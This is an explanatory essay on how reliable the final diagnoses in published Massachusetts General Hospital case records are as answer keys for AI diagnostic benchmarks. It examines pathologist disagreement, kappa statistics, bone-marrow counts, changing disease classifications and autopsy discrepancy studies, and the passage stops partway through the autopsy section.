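# How trustworthy the final diagnoses in published case records are as ground truth

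## What a case record is and how its diagnosis became a test answer

A case record is a published account of a real patient. It gives the complaint, the findings and the test results, then a doctor's discussion of what the disease might be, and finally a diagnosis that the record presents as established. The best-known series is the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, a teaching hospital in Boston, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) has printed for about a century. Each record is based on a clinicopathological conference (CPC), a hospital meeting where a doctor reasons aloud from the findings before a colleague presents the confirmed answer. The Russell Museum's *A Better Way to Teach Medicine*, a short history from the hospital's museum, counts more than 7,000 records since 1923, with forty new ones a year. The series is still running, and *Case 20-2026* (Ahonkhai,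 Heller and Schrader, 2026) described a 38-year-old man with abdominal pain.

Doctors read these records to learn how to diagnose. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now also use them to test language models. They give a model the opening part of a record, ask it what the patient has, and mark the answer correct if it names the same disease as the final diagnosis at the end of the record. The score can be no more reliable than that diagnosis, so it matters how doctors reach it.

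### One record from start to finish

*Case 36-2008* (Brass, Durand and colleagues, 2008) describes a 59-year-old man who had had a headache every day for six months, with a low fever and aching muscles. The record opens with a section called Presentation of Case, which lists events in order and without interpretation. The man's jaws hurt when he chewed, and he passed urine up to 25 times a day. Scans showed thickening of the dura, the tough outer membrane around the brain. Blood tests showed inflammation, but tests for tuberculosis, syphilis, Lyme disease and several fungi were negative. On the third hospital day, doctors removed a piece of the right temporal artery, at the side of the head, to look for giant-cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause sudden blindness. The pathologist (the doctor who examines tissue under the microscope) found no sign of it. The presentation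 ends with the sentence "A diagnostic procedure was performed", without naming the procedure or giving its result.

Next comes the Differential Diagnosis. A differential diagnosis is a list, usually ranked, of diseases that could explain the findings, and the discussant is the doctor who argues for one of them at the conference. Case 36-2008 had several discussants. Steven Brass, a neurologist, argued against tumours and a spinal fluid leak. Marlene Durand went through the infections. John Stone, who took the rheumatic diseases, thought that Wegener's granulomatosis (an inflammation of small blood vessels, now called granulomatosis with polyangiitis) was generally the most likely cause of such findings, but this man had no trouble in his upper airway and lacked the usual antibodies. The pain on chewing pointed to giant-cell arteritis. Stone noted that a biopsy of only one temporal artery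 misses the disease in 20 to 40% of cases, and he argued for sampling the dura and the other temporal artery.

The Clinical Diagnosis, a single line, is inflammation of the dura from either Wegener's granulomatosis or giant-cell arteritis. In the Pathological Discussion, the pathologist James Stone reported that the new biopsies showed inflammation in the left temporal artery that the right one had lacked, and inflammatory cells around small arteries in the dura. Wegener's granulomatosis can attack both places too, but Stone judged it unlikely because he saw little dead tissue, no granulomas outside the vessels and no inflammation of the very smallest vessels. The man took prednisone, a steroid, and his headache improved overnight. Three months later, a scan showed the dura much closer to normal. The record closes with the Anatomical Diagnosis, giant-cell arteritis of the temporal artery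 and small dural arteries. This final diagnosis leaves out two other conditions that the doctors treated or found: a hormone disorder that explained the urine, and severe sleep apnea, which a sleep study revealed more than a year later.

A case record can hold three diagnoses, made by people who had different information. The treating doctors' diagnosis is what they believed before the deciding test, and in Case 36-2008 they were still considering two diseases. The second diagnosis comes from the discussant, whom Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, describe as an expert who typically had no part in the patient's care and works only from the case presentation. Brass told the audience that all the discussants in Case 36-2008 knew the answer, so that record contains no independent attempt. Discussants' published diagnoses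 are sometimes wrong. In 1978, NEJM published a misdiagnosis by Arnold Relman, who edited the journal for years. The final diagnosis is the standard for judging the other two, and in Case 36-2008 it rests on a pathologist's reading of two pieces of tissue, supported by the patient's recovery.

### From the autopsy table to the laboratory

Richard Cabot, a physician at the hospital, and James Homer Wright, its first full-time pathologist, began the conferences in 1910. Cabot got the idea from Walter Cannon, who as a Harvard medical student had wanted real cases in place of four-hour lectures. The early conferences used patients who had died. Each Thursday at noon, an expert worked through a patient's history, took questions, committed to a diagnosis, and then heard the autopsy findings. The Russell Museum calls autopsy the only way to make a definitive diagnosis at that time. In one case,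 a student asked Cabot whether he had considered rheumatic pneumonia. Cabot answered that he had never thought of it, and the autopsy proved the student right.

From 1915 Cabot mailed four records a week to roughly 800 subscribers, who paid five dollars a year. The series moved in October 1923 to the *Boston Medical and Surgical Journal*, which became the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1928. Massachusetts General Hospital's web page *History of the MGH Case Records* says the series started in the journal in 1924. The earlier date is almost certainly right, since Buckley and colleagues collected the published records and the oldest is dated 25 October 1923.

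The evidence behind the final diagnosis changed over the following decades. As fewer patients died undiagnosed and safer anaesthesia let surgeons take tissue from living patients, biopsy often replaced autopsy as the source of the answer. Later diagnoses also relied on blood chemistry, cultures of microbes, genetic tests and detailed imaging. When the hospital's doctors wrote up a patient with mpox in 2022, a public health laboratory had confirmed the diagnosis. The people who announce the answer have also changed, though the hospital's descriptions of who does this differ slightly. According to Massachusetts General Hospital, a member of its Pathology Service still presents the confirmed diagnosis, with evidence. According to the hospital's magazine, Proto (2022), either the pathologist who read the biopsy or the radiologist who read the decisive scan gives the "real diagnosis".

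By 2002, laboratory tests and imaging had become good enough that Nancy Lee Harris, then the new editor, thought truly mysterious cases were becoming rare. She added records about how to treat a patient, in which the discussants know the diagnosis in advance. Case 36-2008 dates from her time as editor.

These editors choose cases for teaching, not to provide an answer key. Benjamin Castleman, who edited a collection of the conferences in 1960, thought a logical and instructive analysis more important than the correct diagnosis. If the discussant of a nearly unsolvable case dealt well with the practical problems, he wrote, "it doesn't matter if the answer is wrong". The selection does help an examiner in one respect, because a good puzzle needs a solution. Proto mentions a record without any diagnosis as a rare exception (readers wrote in with similar patients, and together the doctors identified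 a new disease, TEMPI syndrome). Patients whose illness was never explained are mostly left out, which makes the series look more settled than medicine is.

### Why evaluators of AI use these records

According to Buckley and colleagues, physicians and computing pioneers hoped as early as the late 1950s to build programs that could solve these cases. The records were later used to test INTERNIST-I, an early diagnostic program built on hand-written medical knowledge, and more recently to test large language models. In October 2025, NEJM gave the discussant's role to Dr. CaBot, an AI system built on a large language model, and printed its reasoning about a man with sepsis alongside that of a human expert who had worked from the same presentation. According to Harvard Medical School, this was the first AI-generated diagnosis the journal had published.

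Case records appeal to evaluators mainly because doctors settled the diagnosis before anyone ran the system. Without a final diagnosis, someone would have to read the case, decide what the patient had, and mark the system's answer accordingly, which works only if the marker is the better diagnostician. Generalists are no longer better than the systems on these cases. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) gave 302 records to twenty internists and to AMIE, a Google language model tuned for diagnosis. Unassisted internists included the final diagnosis in their lists of up to ten in 33.6% of cases, compared with 59.1% for AMIE. Buckley and colleagues later measured 84% for OpenAI's o3, but on a different and partly newer set of records, so the two AI figures are not directly comparable. Both companies have since replaced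 these models.

A panel that misses most of the cases cannot tell, by diagnosing afresh, which of the machine's answers are correct. Better doctors would help, but only until the systems match them as well. With a final diagnosis in hand the marker has a much smaller job: deciding whether two phrases name the same disease. The job is small enough that evaluators often pass it to a judge model, a language model that compares the answer with the one on file. In the automated part of their study, McDuff and colleagues simply showed a model the predicted and the true diagnosis and asked for yes or no. (Whether "bacterial endocarditis" matches a longer and more exact name for the same infection still calls for a rule, and the evaluators have to write it.)

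Buckley and colleagues built CPC-Bench from 7,102 records dated October 1923 to February 2025. It has ten kinds of task, including proposing a diagnosis, choosing the next test and interpreting images. To score diagnoses, it uses 377 records from 2015 onwards that contain a Differential Diagnosis section. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the last section containing the term "diagnosis". In Case 36-2008, this rule would correctly select giant-cell arteritis rather than the treating doctors' guess, which named two possible diagnoses.

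The other is the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built it from 304 consecutive NEJM cases from 2017 to 2025. The physician or AI being tested starts with two or three sentences about the case, requests history and tests from a "gatekeeper" model that has the whole record, and then gives one diagnosis. A judge model compares that diagnosis with the one in the published article. Physicians with a median of twelve years' experience got 20% right, and the best AI configuration got 85.5%.

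The gatekeeper makes this benchmark depend on the final diagnosis in a second way. When a player orders a test that the record never mentions, the gatekeeper, which has access to the final diagnosis, invents a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. Nori and colleagues had good reason for this, because answering "not available" had tipped players off that they were on the wrong track. But if a record's final diagnosis were wrong, the invented findings would presumably tend to agree with it.

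### The claim to test

Evaluators score responses against an answer they call the ground truth. They treat it as correct whether or not it is what the patient had. In medicine, a reference standard is the test or procedure that doctors accept as the best available way to establish whether a disease is present. In Case 36-2008, the reference standard for giant-cell arteritis was biopsy of the temporal artery. The reference diagnosis is the answer on file for one patient, and in the benchmarks above, researchers copy it from the record's final diagnosis.

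A respectable reference standard can still yield a wrong reference diagnosis. The man's first biopsy was negative. If his doctors had trusted it and settled on Wegener's granulomatosis, which the rheumatology team considered the most likely inflammatory cause, the record could have ended with the wrong disease. A benchmark built on that record would have contained a label error, a reference diagnosis that is wrong about the patient, and would have marked down any system that correctly answered giant-cell arteritis.

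How often something like that happens is an empirical question, but papers usually offer only a brief reassurance. McDuff and colleagues describe the records as puzzles that generally end in a "definitive, pathology-confirmed diagnosis". The same sentence appears in the study's preprint (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), and neither version includes a reference for it. Buckley and colleagues similarly write of whether a model found the "correct pathological diagnosis", but they chose their 377 cases by the presence of a Differential Diagnosis section, which does not show how anyone confirmed the answer.

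The phrase combines two claims, that a diagnosis is "pathology-confirmed" and that it is "definitive." "Pathology-confirmed" most naturally means that somebody examined tissue. It could also include laboratory tests such as bacterial cultures, since a pathology department may run those laboratories too. Eric Rosenberg, the current editor of the Case Records, is a professor of pathology who directs the hospital's microbiology laboratories. Neither reading includes a radiologist's verdict on a scan, and it is hard to say what would count as confirmation for some of the ten psychiatric cases among McDuff and colleagues' 302. A diagnosis can also be definitive without a tissue examination. The Russell Museum retells the case of a 76-year-old woman with abdominal pain and confusion whose blood held more than twenty times the normal amount of lead. No biopsy established that she had lead poisoning,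 and few doctors would ask for one. Tissue examination doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either, because pathologists can make mistakes.

Much of the appeal of these records depends on whether the two claims hold. If most final diagnoses rest on evidence that any competent specialist would read the same way, an evaluator can grade a system that diagnoses better than every available doctor without having to trust any particular doctor's opinion. If many rest on a contestable reading, the score still depends on a specialist's judgment, made years earlier when somebody at the hospital decided what the patient had.

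## Diagnoses settled by a pathologist's reading of tissue

Pathologists who look at the same slide mostly agree when a disease is plainly present or absent. They often disagree about the cases in between, and a pathologist who rereads the same slide months later may give a different answer. The reliability of a tissue diagnosis therefore depends a good deal on the disease, and also on choices other people made before the slide was prepared.

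### From the patient to the label

An autopsy gives the pathologist every organ, but a biopsy removes one small piece from a chosen site, and the disease may lie elsewhere. In Case 36-2008, the left temporal artery showed disease but the right did not. A biopsy can also miss myeloma, a cancer of the antibody-making plasma cells in the bone marrow, because it can grow in patches. *Combined evaluation of bone marrow aspirate and biopsy* reports patchy growth in nearly 20% of cases. If the needle goes in between two patches, the marrow it removes looks healthy, and the pathologist cannot find the myeloma in that sample however carefully they read it.

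A sample taken from the right place can still be poor. *Advances in estimating plasma cells in bone marrow* (Gantana, Musekwa and Chapanduka, 2024) explains that only the first millilitre of liquid marrow drawn is pure. Later draws contain a lot of blood, which dilutes the plasma cells. A solid core of marrow keeps the cells in place, but in myeloma the cores often come out too small or in fragments.

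The laboratory then preserves the tissue, cuts thin slices and stains them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin, dyes that make cell nuclei stand out. Bad handling can hide what the pathologist needs to see, and one slice can miss a small area of disease that the next slice contains. In a well-run laboratory, these problems seem to have little effect on the reading. For *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers*, a Swedish study, pathologists read 405 breast tumours three times, using up to two separately stained slides per tumour. Readings of the same slide agreed only slightly better than readings of different slides.

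The pathologist then reads the tissue by comparing the shape and arrangement of its cells with the published criteria for each disease. A pathologist can miss a small abnormal area, or see it but use a different threshold from a colleague for calling tissue abnormal. Most research on disagreement between pathologists concerns this step.

If the ordinary stain leaves doubt, the pathologist can order more tests. An immunostain uses an antibody that sticks to a particular protein and colours it, and molecular tests detect changes in genes. These tests settle many questions, but a person usually still has to judge an immunostain. In the Swedish study, pairs of readings agreed 97.3% of the time on whether a tumour carried the oestrogen receptor, and 86.8% of the time on Ki67, a marker of dividing cells. Agreement can be much lower, as in *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning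 algorithm*, where three pathologists graded lung cancers for PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment, and all three agreed in 62% of 199 cases. An antibody can also colour the wrong cells. Gantana and colleagues warn that the antibody for CD138, the usual marker for plasma cells, sometimes stains melanomas and bone tumours.

Finally, the pathologist picks a name from a classification, an official list of diseases with rules for telling them apart. Two pathologists can see the same cells and choose different names, and the list changes every few years.

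### How often readers agree

The best-known measurement comes from *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015). The study recruited 115 practising pathologists in eight US states, and each independently read 60 biopsies from a pool of 240, with one slide per biopsy. Three internationally known breast pathologists had already read all 240 on their own and then met to settle their differences. Their consensus was the reference diagnosis.

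The slides fell into four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of a later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, in which the abnormal cells have not broken out of the milk ducts), and invasive cancer.

Two years later the same group repeated the study on skin. Elmore had once had a skin biopsy that received three different readings, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma, which prompted the work. Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017), in *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, gave 187 pathologists 48 pigmented lesions each, again using a pool of 240 and a panel of three experts as the reference. They sorted the possible diagnoses into five classes by how much further treatment each would call for.

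| Tissue | The expert panel's diagnosis | Readings that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | Benign, no atypia | 87% |
| Breast | Atypia | 48% |
| Breast | DCIS | 84% |
| Breast | Invasive cancer | 96% |
| Skin | Class I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 92% |
| Skin | Class II: moderately abnormal mole | 25% |
| Skin | Class III: severely abnormal mole, or melanoma in situ | 40% |
| Skin | Class IV: thin invasive melanoma | 43% |
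| Skin | Class V: thicker invasive melanoma | 72% |

In both tissues, agreement is highest at the ends of the range. The breast study's overall figure of 75.3% is less informative because the researchers deliberately included many hard cases. Atypia made up 30% of their slides but makes up only 4 to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. After reweighting the skin results to match an ordinary clinic, where most lesions are harmless moles, the researchers estimated that an expert panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses overall, but only 35% in class III and 51% in class IV.

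A participant's disagreement with the panel doesn't prove that the participant was wrong about the patient. The three breast experts on the panel all agreed on only 75% of the slides before discussing them. They eventually classified one slide as invasive cancer because of a tiny area of invasion that two of them had missed at first. Elmore and colleagues say they have no evidence that the panel's diagnoses would predict what happened to the women any better than the participants' would.

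Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier readings. In the skin study, 118 pathologists read the same glass slides again at least eight months later, without being told that they had seen them before. They put the lesion in the same class 67% of the time, and only 35% of the time when they had first put it in class II. When one pathologist's two readings differ, differences in training can't explain it, and neither reading represents a settled opinion.

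### What kappa adds

Percentages of agreement overstate how reliably pathologists agree, because two people who guessed would sometimes give the same answer. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

The skin study contains the numbers for a worked example. Elmore and colleagues compared every pair of pathologists who had read the same slide, which gave 327,072 comparisons. Suppose the only question is whether the lesion is an invasive melanoma, so that classes IV and V count as yes and the other three as no. Scaled down to 1,000 comparisons, their results look like this:

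| | Second reader: invasive | Second reader: not invasive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: invasive | 278 | 85 | 363 |
| First reader: not invasive | 85 | 552 | 637 |
| Total | 363 | 637 | 1,000 |

The readers agreed in 278 + 552 = 830 comparisons, or 0.830. Each reader answered "invasive" 36.3% of the time. If they had done so at random, both would have said "invasive" in 0.363 × 0.363 = 0.132 of comparisons and both "not invasive" in 0.637 × 0.637 = 0.406. Chance agreement is therefore 0.538, and

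kappa = (0.830 − 0.538) / (1 − 0.538) = 0.292 / 0.462 = 0.63.

So the readers achieved a little under two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. For all five classes, Elmore and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.42. Readers agree more when the categories are broader, which matters for case records because they usually end with the name of a disease, not a grade of abnormality.

The breast data are a stronger example. When the diagnoses are reduced to invasive cancer or not, the readers matched the panel in 6,791 of 6,900 readings (98.4%), and kappa is 0.91. However, kappa varies with the mix of cases, and about half the skin lesions in the test were invasive melanomas, a far higher share than any clinic sees. The kappa of 0.63 for skin lesions therefore applies to that set of slides and would not carry over to ordinary clinic patients.

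### Second readings of real diagnoses

In both of these studies, readers had one slide, no extra stains and no colleague to ask. A fairer test is to have another pathologist reread the tissue behind diagnoses that hospitals have issued. *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology* cites a College of American Pathologists review of 116 such studies. The median discrepancy rate was 18.3%, and the median for major discrepancies was 5.9%. The studies used 81 different definitions of "major", so the second figure is a rough guide at best.

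In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) collected 792 suspicious skin lesions as they came in at eight German university hospitals and had eight outside experts each read all of them from digital slides. All eight experts agreed in 53.5% of cases, and at least five agreed in 90.9%. All eight agreed on ten of the 73 lesions whose final diagnosis was non-invasive melanoma.

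The panel's diagnosis differed from the hospital's in 118 cases (14.9%). This is an upper estimate of the hospitals' errors, because some local pathologists had immunostains that the panel never saw, and where the panel had no majority, its most experienced member decided alone. A stricter count includes only the 11 cases (1.4% of the lesions) in which all eight experts independently gave the same diagnosis and the hospital had given another. The panel is less likely to have been wrong in those cases.

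### Counting cells in bone marrow

The criteria for myeloma require that at least 10% of the cells in the marrow be clonal plasma cells, meaning plasma cells descended from a single abnormal one. A patient with a lower percentage usually has monoclonal gammopathy of undetermined significance (MGUS), a milder condition that can precede myeloma.

Someone has to decide which cells are plasma cells before their percentage can be calculated. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, points out that plasma cells range from normal to highly abnormal in appearance and that experienced haematologists classify the borderline ones differently. Suppose two readers examine the same 500 cells, agree that 46 are plasma cells and disagree about eight others. If one reader counts none of the eight and the other counts them all, they report 9.2% and 10.8%. The patient has MGUS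 by the first count but passes the threshold for myeloma by the second. Gitau gives no measured rate for this kind of disagreement in marrow, and the study cited for variability between readers is the breast study by Elmore's group. Gantana and colleagues report from their own earlier work that when plasma cells were few, readers agreed better if they counted cells in three chosen areas than if they estimated the percentage by eye.

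Plasma cell counts also vary by chance, even when the pathologist identifies every cell correctly. According to Gantana and colleagues, pathologists count between 200 and 500 cells. If exactly 10% of the marrow's cells are plasma cells, then under simple random sampling 95% of 500-cell counts would fall between about 7.4% and 12.6%, and 95% of 200-cell counts between about 5.8% and 14.2%.

The choice of sample seems to matter much more than either of these problems. Demyanets, Kaider and colleagues (2020), in *Biological properties of bone marrow plasma cells influence their recovery*, compared a smear of liquid marrow with a solid core from each of 238 patients in Vienna. The median plasma cell count was 7% in the smears and 30% in the cores. Of 145 patients with less than 10% on the smear, 108 had 10% or more in the core. No patient had 10% or more on the smear and less than 10% in the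 core. The smear tended to understate the disease more when the plasma cells looked more malignant.

Guidelines tell doctors to use the higher of the two figures. This is a sensible convention, but Gantana and colleagues say that no accepted reference method exists for checking it. A hospital that took only a smear would have placed many of the Vienna patients on the other side of the cutoff.

Few published myeloma diagnoses will depend on a small difference in the plasma cell count. *Discrepancies between the percentage of plasma cells in bone marrow aspiration* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2017) notes that doctors also look at the amount of abnormal antibody in the blood and at damage to the kidneys, bones and blood. If a patient has failing kidneys, holes in the bones and a marrow half full of plasma cells, eight disputed cells don't change the diagnosis. The threshold matters for a patient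 with 9% or 11% plasma cells and few other signs.

### When the classification changes

Whether a pathologist's reading is correct depends on the classification used, and doctors revise their classifications. The simplest revision is a new name. An evaluator who knows that Wegener's granulomatosis was renamed granulomatosis with polyangiitis can easily match the two.

Changing the boundary between two diagnoses causes more serious errors. The revised myeloma criteria added a second threshold, so 60% or more clonal plasma cells in the marrow is now enough to diagnose active myeloma. Under the older rules, a patient with 65% and no organ damage had smouldering myeloma, a stage that doctors generally watched without treating. An older record could therefore correctly end in "smouldering myeloma", and a strict marker would count a system wrong for answering "active myeloma", even though that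 answer is right under the current rules.

Pathologists can also change where they draw the line between two diagnoses without any formal revision of the criteria. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study in which pathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital, which produces the Case Records, re-read skin lesions that the hospital had diagnosed twenty years earlier. Without knowing the original diagnoses, they classified about a third of the lesions once called atypical or dysplastic moles as melanomas. The review treats this as evidence that pathologists now define melanoma more broadly than they used to.

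Changing standards may not account for the whole third. In the skin study by Elmore's group, pathologists re-read lesions they had put in class II only months earlier, and moved 38% to a higher class and 26% to a lower one. Ordinary inconsistency may therefore explain some of the twenty-year shift, but it cannot explain all of it if the shift ran mostly in one direction.

Century-old records predate today's immunostains and gene tests, so none of them can end in a diagnosis that those tests define. A pathologist may have read the slide correctly by the standards of the time and still have written a name that is now too broad or that doctors have since split into several diseases. To use such a record, an evaluator has to decide what its diagnosis would be called today, which takes a specialist and sometimes the original slide.

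Buckley and colleagues avoid most of this problem by scoring diagnoses only on records from 2015 onwards, though ten years is still long enough for some definitions to change. Gitau treats this instability as general and a correct label as one that fits a professional standard, which later generations may revise. Whether or not that is right, evaluators should know which diagnostic rules were in force when each reference diagnosis was made from tissue.

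### How much better a specialist hospital does

None of these researchers studied the Case Records themselves, and there are good reasons to expect the diagnoses in them to be more reliable than the figures above suggest. The hospital has specialists in most fields. Many of the records describe disease that is advanced by the time anyone takes tissue. More than one person has probably also reviewed a case that will appear in a famous journal.

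Specialist training helps, but it does not eliminate disagreement. In the breast study, pathologists based mainly at an academic medical centre matched the panel in 81% of readings, against 74% for those with no academic connection. *Digital Pathology Allows for Global Second Opinions for Urologic Malignancies* cites a study in which specialists disagreed with the original diagnosis or stage of bladder tumours in 26 to 33% of cases. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* used the readings from the skin study to compare ways of arranging second opinions. Misclassification was lowest when every lesion got a second opinion and every reader had special training in skin pathology, but even then readers still disagreed about melanoma in situ and thin invasive melanoma.

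At one of the German hospitals, the outside panel disagreed with the diagnosis in 11 of 194 cases (5.7%), compared with 107 of 598 (17.9%) at the other seven combined. This hospital required two people to confirm every melanoma and routinely used immunostains on suspicious lesions, and the clinic often passed on what it had seen with a special microscope before the operation. Haggenmüller and colleagues cannot say which of these practices made the difference, and the hospital may also have had easier cases. Still, its disagreement rate, about a third of that at the other hospitals, is the best evidence here that careful procedures make diagnoses more reliable.

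It is tempting to assume that a second reader almost abolishes error. If each reader makes a serious mistake in 5.9% of cases, and the mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.059 × 0.059, or about 0.35%. But mistakes gather in the hard cases. Suppose that one case in ten is hard and a reader gets half of those wrong, while the rest are easy and a reader gets only 1% of them wrong. The average error is still 5.9%. Now both readers are wrong in 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 2.5% of cases, seven times as many. (The split into hard and easy is invented, but the agreement figures for breast and skin suggest something of the sort.)

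This calculation also assumes that the second reader doesn't know the first reader's diagnosis. In a hospital the second reader often does, and may be reluctant to contradict a colleague. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* summarises interviews in which Dutch cancer doctors said they left minor disagreements out of their second opinions to protect their relations with the referring doctor. These doctors were not pathologists, but pathologists may feel the same reluctance.

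A stronger argument is that some diseases are unmistakable under the microscope. A case can baffle physicians for weeks and still be obvious on the slide, for instance if the biopsy is full of a recognisable fungus. Editors choose records because the bedside problem was hard, so their choice is little evidence of whether the slide was hard to read. Routine readings are also very repeatable. *Diagnostic concordance and discordance in digital pathology* pooled 24 studies that compared readings of the same case on glass and on a screen, almost always by the same pathologist. The two readings agreed in 98.3% of cases if trivial differences counted as agreement, and in 92% if they did not. This shows consistency rather than accuracy, since a pathologist can make the same mistake twice, but the agreement is much higher than for moderately abnormal moles.

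Some diagnoses depend on a slide that is hard to interpret. In Case 36-2008 the pathologist ruled out Wegener's granulomatosis largely because certain features were missing. Their absence is weak evidence when the sample is small, for the same reason that the first, normal-looking artery was weak evidence. His conclusion may well be right, but he reached it by weighing probabilities, and another specialist could have weighed them differently.

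The pathologist also usually knows the patient's story. This generally makes the diagnosis better, and Haggenmüller and colleagues think their panel might have been more accurate with more clinical information. But the tissue reading is then not fully independent of the findings in the first half of the record. Suppose a pathologist hears about pain on chewing, looks at an ambiguous artery and leans towards giant-cell arteritis. A discussant or an AI system that reasons from the same pain to the same disease then scores a point, so the clue has been counted twice. Methodologists call this incorporation bias. It makes accuracy look higher than it is because the evidence being tested helped to set the answer. The story makes no difference when the slide is unmistakable, but when the slide is ambiguous, the scoring favours whoever follows the story, even if it points to the wrong disease.

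A reasonable guess is that roughly 1 to 5% of tissue-based diagnoses in modern case records are seriously wrong. The lower end is close to the 1.4% of German lesions on which eight experts unanimously contradicted the hospital's diagnosis, and the upper end is a little below the 5.9% rate of major discrepancies in the American review. Neither figure comes from case records, so the range could be too high or too low. The risk also varies with the disease. It is probably well under 1% for a widespread invasive cancer, but a second panel might easily diagnose a thin melanoma or an early myeloma differently. To measure the rate, researchers would have to retrieve the slides behind a few hundred published records and give them to specialists who had not read the articles.

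## Diagnoses settled by autopsy

An autopsy examines the whole body rather than one small sample. Doctors have long used autopsies to check their diagnoses and have often found errors. Richard Cabot, who began the conferences behind the Case Records, compared doctors' diagnoses with the findings of 1,000 autopsies. He found 40% of the diagnoses inaccurate or incorrect, according to *Concordance between clinical diagnoses and autopsies anatomopathological findings* (Franco, Barbosa and Redondo, 2024).

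Studies like Cabot's treat the autopsy as correct and count the treating doctors' mistakes. They can't show how often the final diagnosis is wrong in case records that end in an autopsy, because that depends on the pathologist's mistakes, which researchers have rarely measured. They are more useful for judging records that end without an autopsy, because they show how much serious disease doctors can miss when they think they understand a patient's illness.

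### What a pathologist can see after death

The pathologist examines the outside of the body, opens it, inspects the organs by eye and takes samples for the microscope. The method works best for disease that leaves a visible mark, such as a torn artery, a clot in the lungs, a tumour or a hole in the bowel. *Autopsy Standardized Mortality Review* (Early, Gilliland and colleagues, 2019) lists examples from a hospital in North Carolina. Doctors had diagnosed a 78-year-old man with heat exhaustion and a painful shoulder, but the pathologist found a bacterial infection of the heart. A 60-year-old woman with a suspected chest tumour turned out to have a ruptured aorta, the main artery from the heart. Pathologists also find many cancers that nobody suspected. The Queen's University Department of Medicine cites a series of 1,105 autopsies in which 44% of the cancers were found only after death, and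 many of those had already spread.

Some fatal conditions leave little or no trace at autopsy. A heart that stopped because of an electrical fault can look normal afterwards. Chemical disorders are also hard to diagnose after death. In one of the Case Records, retold by the Russell Museum, a 54-year-old man collapsed with very little potassium in his blood and died 32 hours after reaching the hospital. He had lived on several bags of sweets a day and had switched to licorice three weeks earlier. Potassium leaks out of the cells soon after death, so a pathologist could not have measured the shortage that disturbed his heart. The doctors could explain it because they had tested his blood while he was alive and had talked to his family.

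Infections fall in between. Microscopy often shows that tissue is infected, but identifying the microbe may require a culture. Pathologists do not always take one, as Nevondo, Kekana and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparison of Ante-Mortem Clinical Diagnosis and Final Autopsy Diagnosis*.

Death also changes the tissue. The pancreas quickly digests itself, and the result is hard to tell apart from tissue that died while the patient was alive. Driessen, Latten and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical diagnoses vs. autopsy findings in early deceased septic patients*, describe a similar problem with the heart. Pathologists found signs of a recent heart attack in four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the four had received chest compressions, which could have caused the damage.

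Even when an autopsy reveals every disease, the pathologist may not know which one killed the patient, and the doctors may not know either. In *Agreement Between Clinical and Anatomopathological Diagnoses in Pediatric Intensive Care* (2021), Rodrigues, Oliveira and colleagues studied 31 children who died in a Brazilian intensive care unit. The autopsies confirmed the doctors' main diagnosis in 27 children but their stated cause of death in only 18. Doctors knew that one four-year-old girl had leukaemia but missed the severe inflammation of the pancreas that killed her. A case record with the final diagnosis "acute lymphoblastic leukaemia" would have been right about her main disease, but the researchers rightly counted her case among the most serious diagnostic failures.

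### The Goldman classes

Most researchers sort these failures with a scheme named after the physician Lee Goldman.

| Class | What the doctors missed | What an earlier diagnosis would have done |
|---|---|---|
| I | The main disease or the cause of death | Changed the treatment, and perhaps cured the patient or prolonged life |
| II | The main disease or the cause of death | Probably nothing |
| III | A disease related to the final illness but not to the cause of death | Not part of the definition |
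| IV | Some other diagnosis of minor importance | Not part of the definition |
| V | Nothing: the doctors and the pathologist agree | Does not apply |

Classes I and II are major discrepancies, and classes III and IV are minor ones. Whether a major discrepancy is class I or class II depends on whether doctors could have helped, so the same disease can fall in either class. Early and colleagues give the example of an unsuspected heart attack, which is class I if the patient arrived with chest pain but class II if the patient arrived in cardiac arrest.

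The distinction between classes I and II matters to a hospital that wants to save lives, but a wrong diagnosis is just as wrong when no treatment existed. The relevant figure for ground truth is therefore the total for both classes.

Even that total leaves out some errors. Shojania and Burton (2008), in *The Vanishing Nonforensic Autopsy*, explain that the studies they reviewed counted no error if the doctors had considered the correct diagnosis at some point. A case record must give a final diagnosis, so having once considered the correct disease would not be enough. The studies also ignored diseases that doctors diagnosed but the patient did not have. Driessen and colleagues counted these separately in their 32 autopsies and found five, compared with 26 missed diagnoses.

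### How often autopsies turn up a missed disease

In the classic study, *The value of the autopsy in three medical eras*, Goldman, Sayson and colleagues (1983) reviewed 100 random autopsies from each of the academic years 1960, 1970 and 1980 at a Boston teaching hospital. In each year, about 10% showed a missed major diagnosis that might have changed the treatment and prolonged the patient's life. Another 12% showed one that would not have changed the treatment, so doctors had missed a major diagnosis in more than a fifth of these patients.

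The steady rate is surprising because ultrasound, radionuclide scans and computed tomography (CT) arrived during those twenty years. Changes in the patients' diseases may partly explain it. Kidney disease and clots in the lungs became less common causes of death, while infections throughout the body became more common, and in 1980 doctors missed 24% of those infections. Goldman and colleagues also found that doctors sometimes missed a major diagnosis because they relied too heavily on the new scans.

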